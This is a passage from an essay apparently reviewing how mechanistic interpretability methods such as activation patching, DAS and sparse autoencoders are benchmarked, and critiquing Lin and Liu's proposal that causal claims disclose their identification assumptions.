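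For most models, this score shows only whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. The benchmark therefore includes a small model that the team trained to solve IOI with a known circuit. Here the score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, an approximation to activation patching called EAP-IG-activations, scored 0.81. Actual activation patching of each connection scored only 0.28, although it had been the best method for reproducing GPT-2's behaviour on the same task. The team ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the low score. It also tests connections one at a time and can miss their joint effects. The result shows that a method can do well at reproducing behaviour without finding the right circuit.

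To test a method on a known circuit, researchers have to train a model to contain that circuit. Ordinary training may produce less tidy mechanisms, so a method could do well on the artificial model and still fail on Llama.

The track for causal variables uses ordinary language models, and researchers have only proposed the algorithms that these models might implement. One algorithm answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. DAS found good matches for both steps, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than the original coordinates of the activations. For the carried digit, accuracy reached only 65% in Llama, even at the best layer, and was at chance in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack this variable or encode it non-linearly, so a low score may mean either that the method failed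 or that the proposed algorithm is wrong.

A high score can be ambiguous too. In a shared task based on the benchmark, one team added non-linear steps to DAS and raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70% (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The organisers warn that the added steps may have learned the variable themselves, and call for more controls. Without such controls, the top-ranked methods may be the ones that are best at making a proposed algorithm fit.

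The benchmark's private test data for IOI contain new names and objects, so a method can't succeed by memorising the public ones. But the variable track leaves out every example that the model gets wrong, so it provides no evidence about how errors arise. Only three teams entered the shared task's circuit track, with no clear winner, and only one entered the variable track.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose judging explanations by their practical usefulness, which would avoid the need for a known mechanism. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical test tells us about other situations only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues add that even results on a test of usefulness should be compared against a random baseline. These objections don't apply if the practical test is the real goal, but the proxy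 tasks are supposed to stand in for something else.

### Would disclosing assumptions help?

Most of these checks test an assumption that researchers could have stated in advance. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose requiring researchers to state such assumptions in any paper that uses causal language. They also list the assumptions behind the main methods.

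| Method | Usual evidence | Assumptions behind the causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A change in the logit difference | The circuit includes every relevant path, patching doesn't activate a dormant one, and the measure captures the behaviour in question |
| Sparse autoencoders | A change in behaviour when a feature is strengthened | The features are the network's own, don't divide further, stand for one concept each, and together cover everything relevant |
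| Causal abstraction | IIA | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, and the search has found a real match |
| Probing with ablation | A loss of performance after removing a concept | The concept is in a few neurons or a small subspace, the ablation removes all of it, and the loss reflects that concept |

Under this proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether their paper makes a causal claim and what supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section. They would have to test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it. The proposal is modeled on econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to state the assumptions that allow them to infer it from their data.

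Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten papers chosen to cover several methods. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. In the second, two coders recorded no such section in 30 papers, but they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a separate section could hardly have appeared. The second audit therefore provides almost no evidence about the full papers. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed.

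The audits also show why a missing section may matter less than it seems. The first audit records no test in the original IOI paper that could have counted against its claim. Yet in that paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, searched for the worst case, and reported a large failure. Readers learned more from that experiment than they would have from a stated assumption that the circuit was complete.

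Researchers also can't disclose an assumption that nobody has noticed yet. Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for not engaging with the problem of dormant paths, which Makelov and colleagues raised only a year after Wang and colleagues' work. Readers learn very little from some of the listed assumptions. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm is already claiming that the match holds under intervention, so calling this an assumption repeats the claim.

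Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new section could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers judge its substance rather than just check that it exists. They also acknowledge that econometricians still argue about their assumptions. They give no evidence that disclosure made econometric findings more reliable, or that interpretability papers with fuller disclosure hold up better. A list of assumptions would still help reviewers who don't know the method, and would make it harder to present IIA as proof of a mechanism. But requiring researchers to test an assumption, or to say what would refute it, seems much more valuable than requiring them to list it. Researchers could compare how often later work overturns claims made with and without such tests.
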